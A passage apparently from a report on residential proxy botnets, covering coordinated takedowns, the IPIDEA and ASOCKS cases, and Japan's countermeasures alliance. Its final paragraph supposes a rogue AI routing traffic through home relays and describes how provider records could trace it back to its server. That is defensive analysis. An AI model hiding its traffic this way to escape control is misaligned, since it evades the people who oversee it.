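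Lumen mainly recommends acting against several botnets and their sales websites at the same time. Events in 2026 support this, because NetNut was still available to IPIDEA's customers for five months and other services were available to ASOCKS within hours. A joint operation would take longer to prepare and would need cooperation from countries where many of the operators live. Japan's government has begun to organise this work nationally through a Residential Proxy Countermeasures Alliance, which it set up after finding that attacks through household devices had caused about ¥3 billion in online banking losses in 2024.

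Fraud of this kind justifies most of these measures, even if a rogue AI never uses a home relay. Against a rogue AI, the providers' records might be more useful than their blocks, because a list of the servers that infected home devices were contacting could lead investigators to a gateway, and from there to the machine running the model.
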